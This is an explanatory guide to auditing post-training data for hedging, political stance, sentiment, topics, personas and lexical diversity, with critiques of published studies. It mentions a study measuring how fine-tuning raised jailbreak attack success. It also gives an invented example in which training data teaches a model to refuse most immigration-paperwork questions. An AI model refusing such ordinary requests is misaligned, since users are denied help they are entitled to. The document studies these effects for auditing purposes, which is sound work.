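Searching for words such as "may", "might", "possibly" and "seems" is the way to find hedges that takes the least compute. The search will wrongly flag "You may use the side entrance" and mentions of the month of May, and it will miss "The evidence for this is thin" and "I'd put it at 60%". A judge model can use the whole sentence to classify whether the wording weakens the claim, but it takes more compute and its errors need checking by hand. Word lists are still useful for comparing two datasets on the same subject, where the false matches are likely to be similar. They are risky for comparing legal answers with medical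 ones, because lawyers use "may" to grant permission.

The share of answers that contain a hedge depends on how long the answers are. If one sentence in twenty contains a hedge, independently of the others, then 23% of five-sentence answers will contain at least one, and so will 64% of twenty-sentence answers. A dataset of longer answers will therefore have a higher rate even if its individual claims are hedged no more often. The auditor can avoid this by counting hedged claims as a share of all claims.

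Even a careful count of hedges doesn't show whether they are justified by the evidence or only a habit. Two datasets could each hedge 30% of their claims, with about 85% of all claims true. In one, 60% of the hedged claims and 95% of the unhedged claims are true, so a hedge is a sign that a claim is less reliable. In the other, hedged and unhedged claims are equally likely to be true, so the hedges carry no information about accuracy. An auditor has to check a sample of claims against the facts to tell the datasets apart. For claims with no settled answer, the auditor can check whether informed people disagree.

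Even a justified hedge can train a model to hedge in the wrong places. SFT trains the model to hedge where the writer of the answer was unsure, but the model may be more or less likely than the writer to answer correctly there.

In preference data, annotators who can't verify an answer may prefer the one that sounds surer, and DPO would then teach the model to sound sure. To check, an auditor can take the pairs in which only one answer hedges and count how often that answer lost. If it lost in 58% of 2,000 such pairs, the result would be about seven standard deviations from an even split. Annotators might still have been reacting to something other than the hedging, since hedged answers may be longer or less often correct. The auditor should therefore repeat the count among pairs of similar length and, where possible, similar accuracy.

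How hedged training text affects a model is a separate question, which researchers tested in 2026 with matched pairs of short passages about animal welfare. The passages in each pair covered the same topic but differed in one of ten language features, with 100 pairs per feature. In a hedging pair, one passage read "There is an animal trapped in the ventilation shaft", while the other described an animal "possibly trapped" there and sensor readings that "could indicate other movement sources".

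The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, separately on the 100 passages with a feature and the 100 without it, repeating each run with five random seeds. They then gave the models 50 questions, such as whether octopus farming is acceptable, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to two prepared answers for each question. One answer sided with the animals, and the other acknowledged their suffering but decided against them.

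Both models leaned less towards the animals after training on hedged passages than after training on assertive ones, and both differences were statistically significant. A separate feature, which contrasted "conclusively confirmed" with "preliminary" findings, had an effect in the same direction, but it was significant only in the smaller model.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hedging, since the hedged passages differ from the assertive ones in content too, leaving open whether there is an animal in the shaft at all. The prepared answers also differ in style. Those that side with the animals tend to be plain declarations, while the others more often concede a point before a "but". A model trained on declarations might come to prefer declarations regardless of their content. The researchers had reason to worry about wording, because in an earlier version of the test, hedging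 and moral vocabulary seemed to have strong effects that vanished once the test texts used matching vocabulary.

The experiment also measured the models' opinions, not how often they hedged. It is evidence that hedged text can weaken a stance a model already holds, at least with 100 short passages and small models. It doesn't show that a model trained on a dataset in which 30% of claims are hedged will hedge 30% of its own claims.

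### Stance

A stance is a position for or against a named target, so the label depends on the target as well as the text. An article can support a congestion charge and oppose a higher fuel tax. The usual labels are "support", "oppose" and "neutral". The neutral label often covers texts that weigh both sides as well as texts that never mention the target. An auditor who wants to know how balanced a dataset is should count these two groups separately.

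*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive measurement of stance in real training data. It covers the data behind OLMo 2, whose developers published the datasets for each stage of training, and the pretraining data of Falcon 2 and Pythia.

The pretraining datasets were too large to label in full, so Ceron and colleagues drew samples by reservoir sampling. In its basic form, the program keeps the first N documents it reads. It then keeps each later document, the kth, with probability N/k, replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample. After one pass, every document has had the same chance of ending up in the sample, and the total number of documents doesn't have to be known in advance. Trial samples of 100,000 and 200,000 documents gave nearly the same political shares.

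A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| OLMo 2 dataset | Documents labelled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (pretraining) | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Dolmino (late pretraining) | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| SFT data | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| DPO data | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

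The reliability of these ratios depends on the judge's errors. Ceron and colleagues tested it on 4,434 American news articles, and its labels matched human labels on 75% of them. It labelled 14.1% of the neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. At the same error rates, it would have flagged about a seventh of the training documents as left-leaning, but it flagged only 1.5–5%. Most training documents have nothing to do with politics and are presumably easier to recognise as neutral than news articles. The error rates from the news articles therefore can't be used to correct the shares in the table.

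A bigger problem is that the judge mistook neutral articles for left-leaning ones 2.6 times as often as for right-leaning ones. In the pretraining data of the three models, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by a factor of 2.3 to 3.1. If many of the flagged documents are really neutral, the judge's bias could account for much of that imbalance. The ratios in the SFT and DPO data are too high to explain this way, unless its errors are more skewed on chat answers than on news. Hand-labelling a few hundred chat answers would show whether they are.

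Ceron and colleagues also checked for a political lean without relying on the judge, by looking at which news outlets the pretraining documents came from. Most outlets on their list lean left, but after adjusting for this, they still found that left-leaning outlets supplied 59–65% of the news documents. This supports a lean to the left, but a smaller one, less than two to one, and only among documents from known outlets.

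The table has one combined count for chosen and rejected answers in the DPO data, so we can't tell from the ratio of 6.3 which way training pushed the model. If left-leaning text was equally common in chosen and rejected answers, the push may have been small.

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues measured stances on eight policy issues, such as environmental protection and restricting migration. The same judge read the politically leaning documents, and for each issue they computed

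(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. The score runs from −1 to 1 and ignores neutral documents. In the SFT data, 1% of the political documents supported restricting migration and 6% opposed it, which gives a score of about −0.7. That score rests on roughly 200 documents out of 193,447. It would be the same if there were 200,000 of them, so the auditor should report the number of documents beside it.

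Stance was also harder to label than political leaning. Two people labelled 200 documents and agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was highest on migration, at 0.81, and lowest on economic policy, at 0.39. The judge also did best on migration, but it did worst on law and order.

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' own stances using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement, including paraphrases and reversals, and sampled 30 answers to each version. Across the eight issues, OLMo 2's stances correlated closely with those in its training data, with correlations ranging from 0.88 between the base model and Dolma to 0.93 between the DPO model and the DPO data.

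A correlation over eight issues is imprecise evidence that stance carries over. The usual 95% interval around 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98, so the slight rise from one stage to the next could easily be noise. More importantly, the three models' pretraining datasets have almost identical stances, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between them, so OLMo 2's opinions would match Falcon 2's training data about as well as its own. Showing that the data's stance shapes the model's would require training models on datasets with different stances. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlation does not establish causality.

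Two stance scores can have the same name but measure opinions about different targets. The models supported an "open foreign policy", while the pretraining documents leaned slightly against it. Ceron and colleagues read the material and found that the test statements were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were mostly about subjects such as the Middle East, Guantanamo and American trade.

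### Sentiment

Sentiment tools score how positive or negative a text sounds. People often use these scores as a substitute for stance, but they are a poor one. "It's a disgrace that the city scrapped its congestion charge" is negative in tone but supports the charge, and sarcastic praise of the charge can sound positive while opposing it. An auditor who wants to know whether a dataset favours something should label each text's stance towards that specific target. Tone is still worth measuring for other purposes, such as checking whether a dataset's answers are relentlessly cheerful.

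In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) examined whether easily computed dataset statistics, such as length, toxicity, variety of vocabulary and sentiment, could help explain why fine-tuning can make a model easier to attack. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets: general instructions (Alpaca), engineering, law, cybersecurity, and two collections of harmful requests with compliant answers. They then attacked each model with three automated methods for finding prompts that draw out harmful answers. They measured sentiment with TextBlob, a simple tool that rates a text from −1 to 1.

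The scores confirm that tone is a poor indicator of content. Answers in the two harmful datasets, which explain things like how to steal a car, averaged 0.08, compared with 0.10 for Alpaca's answers.

Pandey and colleagues found that prompt sentiment correlated with attack success at −0.66 (p = 0.003), meaning that more negative prompts went with more vulnerable models. Longer answers also went with greater vulnerability (correlation 0.71, p = 0.0009). Answer sentiment had almost no correlation with attack success (−0.04).

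Those p-values are the ones these correlations would have with 18 independent observations. But there were only six datasets, each attacked in three ways, and a dataset's average sentiment is the same for all three attacks. With six observations, a correlation of 0.71 has a p-value above 0.1.

Two of the six datasets, the harmful ones, also dominate the result. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time on the original model, 20–22% after training on any of the four ordinary datasets, and 43% and 62% after training on the harmful ones. The harmful datasets have longer answers and more negative prompts, because people who ask about crimes use unpleasant words. Any feature that sets these two datasets apart from the other four will correlate with vulnerability, whether or not it contributes to it. Pandey and colleagues followed up with a causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a feature's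 effect passes through changes inside the model. But their causal diagram leaves out the harmfulness of the content, so the analysis can't separate the effect of harmfulness from that of tone.

The same researchers also retrained the model on altered versions of the cybersecurity dataset and one of the harmful datasets, then attacked it again. For each of six features, they removed the fifth of the samples with the highest or lowest values, depending on which end they suspected of doing harm. Attack success fell by 5.56% for the cybersecurity dataset. For the harmful dataset, it fell by up to 14.89%, when they selected samples by prompt sentiment, and by 8.51% when they selected by answer length.

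These percentages appear to represent only a few prompts. The published success rates are all multiples of 1.25 points, as they would be with 80 test prompts. On that basis, one of the attacks originally succeeded on 18 prompts for the cybersecurity model (22.5%) and 47 for the harmful one (58.8%). The 5.56% fall for the cybersecurity model would then be one prompt, and the 14.89% and 8.51% falls for the harmful model would be seven and four. Even a change of seven prompts out of 80 is suggestive at best.

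With more test prompts, removing samples would give stronger evidence than correlation, because the researcher changes the data and observes the effect. It would still need a comparison with a model trained without a random fifth of the samples, since a smaller harmful dataset might do less damage whichever samples were removed. Even a larger fall than in that comparison would show only that the removed samples mattered, not that their tone did, because the most negative prompts may also contain the most harmful requests. Testing the effect of tone would require rewriting the same requests in milder language and training a model on each version, much as Kim and Kim rewrote their refusals.

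## How are the topics and personas in a dataset found and counted?

To compute rates for each kind of prompt, a reviewer has to know what kinds the dataset contains, and in a collection of a million examples nobody knows this in advance. Reviewers usually find out with a program that groups similar texts, names each group and counts its members.

### From texts to clusters

The program first computes an embedding of each text. Embeddings often have a thousand or more dimensions, and in so many dimensions most texts lie at similar distances from one another, so dense groups are hard to find. Many pipelines therefore compress the embeddings, often with UMAP, which records each text's nearest neighbours and searches for a layout in fewer dimensions that keeps neighbours together. *Evaluating BERTopic on Open-Ended Data* (2025), a study of daily narratives in Belgian Dutch, reduced its embeddings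 from 1,024 dimensions to 5.

A clustering algorithm then forms the groups. With k-means, the reviewer chooses the number of clusters, k. The program places k centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers

Σ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of text i and μ(i) is the centre of its cluster. HDBSCAN, the main alternative, looks for regions where texts lie densely and leaves the rest unassigned as outliers. Here the reviewer sets the smallest size a cluster may have, not the number of clusters.

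Finally, a language model reads some members of each cluster and writes a title for it, and the program counts all the members. Before language models wrote the titles, packages such as *BERTopic* (2022) described a cluster by the words that are frequent in it and rare elsewhere.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to study how people use its models. The system has a model summarise one aspect of each conversation, such as the task, and clusters embeddings of the summaries with k-means. It then arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy. On 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, it put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A model wrote those chats from a list of categories, so they were probably easier to sort than real ones. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate,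 running it on Olmo 3's 2.15 million SFT examples would cost about $1,050.

### Topic models and fixed lists

Clustering puts each text in a single group. An answer about tax rules for restaurants has to go under tax or under restaurants. Topic models, which are older, let a text belong to several topics at once. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, set out the best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), before arguing that features read from inside a model can serve as topics too. In LDA, each topic k is a list of word probabilities β, and each document has its own topic proportions θ. The probability that any given word in the document is w is

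Σₖ θₖ βₖ,w

Fitting the model means finding the topics and proportions that best explain the words in the dataset. The restaurant answer might be 60% tax and 40% restaurants, and a topic's share of the dataset is its average proportion across documents. The drawback is that LDA ignores word order and has little information to use in a short prompt.

A reviewer can also skip discovery and have a judge model assign each text to a category on a fixed list. Because the categories are the same for every dataset, their shares can be compared, and the reviewer can correct the shares for the judge's errors like any other rate. However, this method can't identify a topic that isn't on the list.

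*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed list of 12 tasks to compare two public SFT datasets, the data for Tulu 3 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) and SmolTalk (made for small conversational models). Llama 3.3 70B labelled the samples by task and rated how clear and specific the user's request was.

| | Tulu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Samples labelled | 911,782 | 1,024,791 |
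| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
| Information seeking | 25% | 20% |
| Coding | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | about 10% | about 30% |
| More than one exchange | 5% | 70% |
| Requests rated good or excellent | 83% | 85% |

The quality ratings are the weakest part of the comparison. SmolTalk's ratings add up to only 306,660 samples, less than a third of the dataset. The ratings also depend on the model used as judge. In a trial on 30,000 samples from each dataset, Qwen2 72B rated many more requests "excellent" than Llama did. Djuhera and colleagues chose Llama partly because its ratings were more spread out, but a wider spread doesn't make ratings more accurate.

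Labelling individual samples corrected a misleading estimate of how much of SmolTalk is mathematics. The share is only 4.6% based on the stated purpose of each source, but 23% based on the labels, partly because a source listed under "reasoning" consists of mathematics problems. That source and the official mathematics source together hold about 148,000 samples, so at least 85,000 of the samples labelled as mathematics came from other sources, which were not meant for mathematics.

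A topic's share of the training data was a poor guide to the model's skill at that topic. Tulu 3 has about 330,000 mathematics samples and SmolTalk about 230,000, yet Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after training on either dataset (74.4% and 74.8%).

### Where clusters go wrong

The number of clusters depends on researchers' choices, even when an algorithm seems to determine it. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) ran HDBSCAN on 270,926 documents from education forums on Reddit, with a minimum cluster size of 541. The researchers requested 10 to 15 topics. Five of the six runs produced 6 clusters and left 3,956 documents unassigned, while the other produced 12 clusters and left 14,015 unassigned. Neither result is the true number of topics, and the minimum cluster size meant that a subject found in only 500 documents could not form its own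 cluster.

K-means also hides small groups, because it has to assign them to some centre and usually merges them into a larger neighbour. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or users to protect privacy, which makes sense for private chats but doesn't help an auditor looking for something rare. The auditor can cluster the outliers again, split the large clusters further, and count names and repeated phrases directly. Olmo 3's developers found their surplus of Natsuki role-play by counting fictional characters.

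Results can also change from run to run, because UMAP and the starting centres in k-means involve randomness. The adjusted Rand index measures how far two clusterings agree. It starts from the share of text pairs that both clusterings treat alike, either together or apart, and corrects for chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between two clusterings can be scored so that identical ones get 1 and unrelated ones get about 0. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard methods often score only about 0.72 against their own reruns. LDA's results also vary between runs. In *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025), the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) mattered more with 5 topics than with 200.

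Rerunning the clustering with new random seeds shows which clusters to trust. *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026) reran its ten best settings with six seeds each and chose one that scored well and varied little. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) checked every topic against runs with five other seeds to find those that did not reappear. A reviewer who reports that 8% of a dataset is medical advice should also report how much that figure varies between seeds.

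A cluster can be perfectly stable and still not be a topic. Embeddings also encode style, language and source, and these can outweigh subject matter. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, clustered newspaper articles, summaries of bills and executive orders that people had already sorted into 21 policy topics. They measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. With one small embedding model, purity was only 0.27. It rose to 0.41 after they removed information about the source. To do this, they looked for the linear map P that changes the embeddings X as little as possible while leaving them uncorrelated with the source C:

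minimise E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0

All ten embedding models they tried improved, though none got above 0.48 on the three sources together.

This remedy suits sources that cover the same subjects. In post-training data, most of the mathematics may come from mathematics datasets, so removing the source would also remove much of the topic. Embedding a short description of each text's topic, as Clio does, is often safer and still leaves out most of the style.

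Cluster titles are another weak point, since the model that writes them is given only a few members of each cluster. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025) tests clusters by having annotators read some members, infer a category, and apply it to other documents. There was no statistically detectable difference between the best language models and human annotators on this task.

The same idea can correct a count. Suppose a cluster titled "medical advice" contains 8,000 of a dataset's 100,000 texts. The reviewer shows a judge the title and a random sample of texts from inside and outside the cluster, excluding any that were used to write the title. If the title fits 85% of the texts from the cluster and 4% of the others, the dataset contains about 6,800 + 3,680 = 10,480 texts of medical advice. Using the cluster's size as the count would understate the total by almost a quarter, and more than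 a third of the medical advice is outside the cluster.

### Who is speaking

A persona is the kind of speaker a text presents. Reviewers can code it independently of the topic by recording the speaker's role (such as tutor, salesperson or friend), manner, and values (such as putting a sale ahead of candor). They should code the user and the assistant separately, because SFT normally trains the model to imitate only the assistant.

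*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) offers a ready-made scheme for describing a persona's manner. It describes assistants on eight axes: register, structure, density, warmth, explanation, jargon, certainty and emoji use. For users, it separates background, such as age and occupation, from writing style. The assistant axes cover only presentation, so a reviewer would have to add axes for the assistant's values.

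Clustering by topic can hide a persona completely. Suppose the assistant in a dataset plays down the faults of whatever it discusses in 3% of its answers on every topic, from cooking to tax. A million examples would then include 30,000 such answers, but no cluster would stand out. If a model titles each cluster after reading ten of its members, about three-quarters of those samples would contain no such answer, and the model would still name the other clusters after their subjects. To find the persona, the reviewer can have a judge describe each speaker without mentioning the topic, and then cluster those descriptions.

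Researchers have measured the variety of synthetic personas in several ways. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), two experts coded ten personas written by GPT-4o. Each persona had a different job, but all the jobs were white-collar, in technology, business and management, and all the personas were aged 27 to 50. The coders agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.949, where 1 is perfect), but age and occupation are much easier to code than values. *Persona Generators* (2026) comes closer to measuring values. It gives each persona a questionnaire and measures how much of the range of possible answers the group covers, so ten personas with different jobs but identical opinions would add little variety.

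The mix of personas also depends on which model creates them. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had several models create personas from personality-test answers. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced more women, two Llama models produced more men, and 29% of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary. If several models wrote a dataset, the reviewer should count personas separately for each model.

A long list of personas doesn't guarantee varied text. Doan and colleagues had a model rewrite 800 prompts in the voice of a given persona, and a judge decided whether each rewrite showed that persona's style. The judge saw the style in 3.1% of rewrites when the model was given no persona, 5.5% with a 13-word description in the format of PersonaHub, a large public collection, and 69.2% with a 280-word profile that included explicit writing habits. Counting the short descriptions would have greatly overestimated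 the variety of the writing. A dataset can also omit the personas used to generate it. When Doan and colleagues generated assistant replies, they showed the model a persona description but left it out of the stored examples, so an auditor of such data can examine only the text.

### Crossing topics with traits

Once each example has a topic and a trait label, the reviewer can compute the trait's rate within each topic. In an invented example dataset, 3% of answers are refusals, the same as in the reference dataset.

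| Topic of the prompt | Answers | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Writing help | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| General facts | 5,600 | 112 | 2% |
| Immigration paperwork | 400 | 348 | 87% |
| All | 20,000 | 600 | 3% |

The overall rate is not concerning, but a model trained on this data would probably refuse most questions about immigration paperwork. A random sample of 500 answers would include only about ten on that subject.

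The clusters in such a table should come from the prompts alone. If the reviewer clusters whole conversations, refusals may be grouped together because they are worded alike, and the table will show a high refusal rate for a cluster that isn't a real topic. A hundred topics and ten traits give a thousand rates to compare, so the reviewer needs to correct for multiple testing and should hand-check the judge's labels in any cell that stands out.

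Ratings of the Tulu 3 dataset show the same pattern in real data. Llama rated 5% of all requests "very poor". The share was 0.2% in mathematics, 26.9% in brainstorming and 41.6% in the leftover category, "others", which makes up less than 3% of the dataset but contains nearly a quarter of its very poor requests.

The same table helps explain why filtering for quality also changed the balance of topics. Djuhera and colleagues first built a smaller mix from about 100,000 samples of each dataset, keeping only requests rated "excellent" with good answers. In Tulu 3, 96% of mathematics requests had that rating but only 34% of information-seeking ones did, and information seeking fell to 12% of the mix.

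### When the model learns the cross-tabulation

Topic is only one feature of a prompt. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that Tulu 3 had learned to associate the wording and format of prompts with the kind of answer that usually followed them in the training data. Developers assemble post-training data from separate sources, or chunks, each with its own quirks of wording and format. If the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, a model may learn that formal language calls for code.

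That seems to have happened with Tulu 3. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and the trained model sometimes answered formally worded questions about language with code. In one mathematics source, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sources. The answers in that source often use sympy, a Python library for algebra. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to test problems without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and got more answers wrong, because it couldn't run the code and made up the output.

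Djuhera and colleagues could not have found the LaTeX link with their 12 task categories, because all of those prompts count as mathematics. Murray and colleagues used much finer categories. They had a model write ten short descriptions of each prompt, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten of each answer, then grouped the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. They had tried embedding whole prompts, but meaning and syntax were hard to separate. To trace a bad answer, their tool retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data and counts how often each prompt cluster occurs with them. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 descriptions came from answers to formal, elaborate prompts. Such a count is more informative when compared with how common those prompts are in the whole dataset.

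For two of the links, Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data, which gives much stronger evidence that the data was responsible. Tulu 3 often ended its answers to two-part mathematics problems by saying it hoped the answer was correct, a phrase that appears in 93% of the training answers to such problems. Models trained without the phrase never used it. The other link came from about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as James Watt inventing the airplane. After training on them, the model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples, or adding questions with true premises, made such denials less common.

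Those 250 examples are less than 0.03% of the dataset, too few to form their own cluster when the minimum cluster size was 541. A cross-tabulation could have revealed them if someone had thought to separate questions of the form "When did X invent Y?", because nearly all the answers would have been corrections.

Personas can act as cues in the same way. Nearly a third of Tulu 3's samples come from sources whose prompts GPT-4o wrote from persona descriptions. Murray and colleagues found that including a character's backstory in a prompt affected how the model formatted its solutions to math problems, in the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

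Before they searched the data, Murray and colleagues already knew what had gone wrong. But a reviewer working before training would find thousands of equally strong links, most of them intended, such as the one between questions about Python and answers containing code. Murray and colleagues' experiments don't provide a way to predict which unintended links a model will learn.

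## How is lexical diversity measured, and what does it say about a dataset?

Lexical diversity is the variety of words and phrases in a body of text. A reviewer can measure it before training and without knowing which phrases to look for, whereas Murray and colleagues started from a trained model's known mistakes. Some measures detect repetition within a short passage and others detect repetition between texts, so the same data can score as varied on one measure and repetitive on another.

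### Counting different words

The simplest measure, the type-token ratio (TTR), divides the number of different words (types, V) by the total number of words (tokens, N):

TTR = V / N

"The cat sat on the mat" has 5 types in 6 tokens, so its TTR is 0.83. If the sentence appears twice, there are still 5 types but 12 tokens, so the TTR falls to 0.42.

The TTR also falls as ordinary writing gets longer, though more slowly, because more of its words have already appeared. Heaps' law describes the vocabulary V of a text of N words as V = K·N^β, with β below 1, so the TTR shrinks in proportion to N^(β−1). Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fitted this curve to models' answers to a public set of questions. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, β was 0.53, which means that ten times as much text would have a TTR about a third as high. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025),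 in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured a TTR of 0.017 on one month's 764,838 prompts and 0.023 on a sample of 213,779 of them.

Distinct-n applies the same idea to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

distinct-n = different n-grams / all n-grams

All five two-word runs in the cat sentence are different, so its distinct-2 is 1. If the sentence is written twice, it has 6 different runs out of 11, and its distinct-2 falls to 0.55. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) points out that distinct-n is essentially a TTR for n-grams and has the same problem, which is that it tends to fall as a text gets longer.

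The moving-average TTR (MATTR) corrects for length by averaging the TTR over every window of, say, 50 consecutive words. The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is the average number of words a text runs before its TTR drops to 0.72. *Reviews Matter* (2018), which applied MTLD to 28 million chapters of fan fiction, describes the procedure. A program reads the text word by word and updates the TTR. When the TTR reaches 0.72 or less, the program counts one "factor" and starts afresh with the next word. Any words left at the end count as a fraction of a factor, (1 − TTR)/(1 − 0.72). The program then does the same from the last word to the first, and if F is the number of factors in each direction,

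MTLD = ½ (N/F_forward + N/F_backward)

Repeating the cat sentence halves its TTR but lowers its MTLD only from 10.1 to 9.5. Such short texts only illustrate the arithmetic. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients, excluded conversations with fewer than 100 words from the patient because MTLD is unstable below that length.

MATTR and MTLD only detect repetition within a short stretch of text. A dataset made of one varied 300-word answer copied a thousand times would have almost the same MTLD as the answer itself.

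### Repetition between texts

Self-BLEU compares each text with the others. BLEU, a score from machine translation, combines the shares p₁ to p₄ of a text's one- to four-word runs that also occur in a reference text, with a penalty B for being too short:

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

Self-BLEU treats the rest of the dataset D as the reference and averages the results:

Self-BLEU = (1/|D|) Σ BLEU(d, all other texts)

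A higher Self-BLEU means more repetition. Some researchers compare texts pair by pair, while others, including Schaffelder and Gatt, compare each text with all the others at once. Using all the others gives each phrase more chances to match, so values from the two methods aren't comparable. Self-BLEU is slow to compute. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, estimated that it and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours on about 50,000 instructions.

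Self-repetition is cheaper. For each four-word run i in a text, a program counts the number Nᵢ of other texts that contain it. The text's score is

log(Σ Nᵢ + 1)

and the dataset's score is the average over its texts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are copies of one 203-word answer, which contains 200 four-word runs. Each copy scores log(200 × 99 + 1), or 9.9. If the other answers score about 3.0, the dataset's average rises only to about 3.1, but sorting the answers by score puts the copies at the top.

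The compression ratio (CR) uses an ordinary file compressor, gzip, which replaces a string that has occurred before with a short pointer to the earlier copy. The more repetitive the text, the smaller the compressed file:

CR = original size / compressed size

Gzip searches back only about 32,000 characters, so it misses copies further apart than that. Sorting a file by template can also raise its compression ratio. A reviewer should shuffle both datasets before comparing them and use self-repetition to find distant copies.

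Papers define the compression ratio in opposite directions. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic divide the compressed size by the original size, so a low value means more repetition. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues describe the same division in words, but their equation divides the original size by the compressed size. In *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a table marks lower values as more diverse, but an appendix describes them as more redundant. Text shrinks under gzip, so a ratio above 1 must be the original size divided by the compressed size, and higher values mean more repetition. By this test, the table is right. Anyone reporting a compression ratio should state whether higher or lower values mean more repetition.

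### Repeated sentence structure

Two texts can share a sentence structure but hardly any words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, give the examples "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

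To measure this kind of repetition, a program replaces every word with a tag for its part of speech and compresses the tags:

CR-POS = size of the tag sequence / its compressed size

There are only a few dozen tags, so CR-POS values are higher than word-level ratios, typically 5 to 6 compared with 2.3 to 2.9. They also seem to depend on the tagging software. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues report a CR-POS of 6.21 for the instructions in Dolly, while Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, report 5.84. Both report the same word-level ratio (2.58), so the difference most likely comes from the tagging. A reviewer comparing two datasets should tag both with the same program.

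CR-POS gives one number for the whole dataset, but a reviewer can also list the repeated structures. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues define a syntactic template as a sequence of part-of-speech tags that recurs at least a set number of times; in practice they used the 100 most frequent sequences. When they prompted the open model OLMo 7B with instructions for synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories, 99.1% of its texts contained a six-tag template, compared with 82.6% when they prompted it with snippets of pretraining text. But longer texts have more chances to contain a template, and the number of templates per word differed much less (0.014 against 0.012).

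About three-quarters of the model's templates were among the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in a sample of its pretraining data, compared with 35% of the templates in human-written text. A frequent template may therefore just be a common English construction. It becomes informative when it is much more frequent in the audited dataset than in a reference dataset.

### Making lengths equal

Text length also affects the compression ratio. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.62 for news articles averaging 452 words, and 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles. Researchers usually correct for this by cutting the texts to equal length. Tang and colleagues discarded texts under 100 words, cut the rest to exactly 100, and compared the same number of texts from each method.

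Controlling for length can change the ranking of datasets, as it did for five public sets of instructions that Shaib, Barrow and colleagues examined:

| Dataset | CR, full texts | CR, length controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 2.58 | 2.83 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Open Assistant | 2.89 | 2.37 |
| Alpaca | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 4.19 | 6.04 |

Dolly drops from most varied to third, and Open Assistant rises from third to first.

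Truncation discards the end of a long text, including any stock closing line. In Tulu 3's data, it would have removed many copies of a closing line expressing hope that the answer was correct. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) avoids truncation by ranking each text's diversity in one of ten bands relative to other texts of the same length. This works for scores computed on a single text, such as MTLD, but not for a compression ratio computed over a whole file.

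### Which scores to report

Many of these scores duplicate one another. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues computed them for human-written news texts and for summaries by six models, and found that the compression ratio correlated moderately or strongly with most of the others, including the TTR family. Self-repetition correlated with it only moderately, and Self-BLEU correlated weakly. CR-POS separated human from model summaries most often. The researchers recommend reporting the two compression ratios, self-repetition and Self-BLEU, along with the length of the texts.

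The case for reporting Self-BLEU is the weakest. It may correlate poorly with the other scores because it measures something different, or because it hardly varies. On one of the two news collections, it was 0.003 or less for seven of the nine sources. For a large dataset, the other three scores are probably enough.

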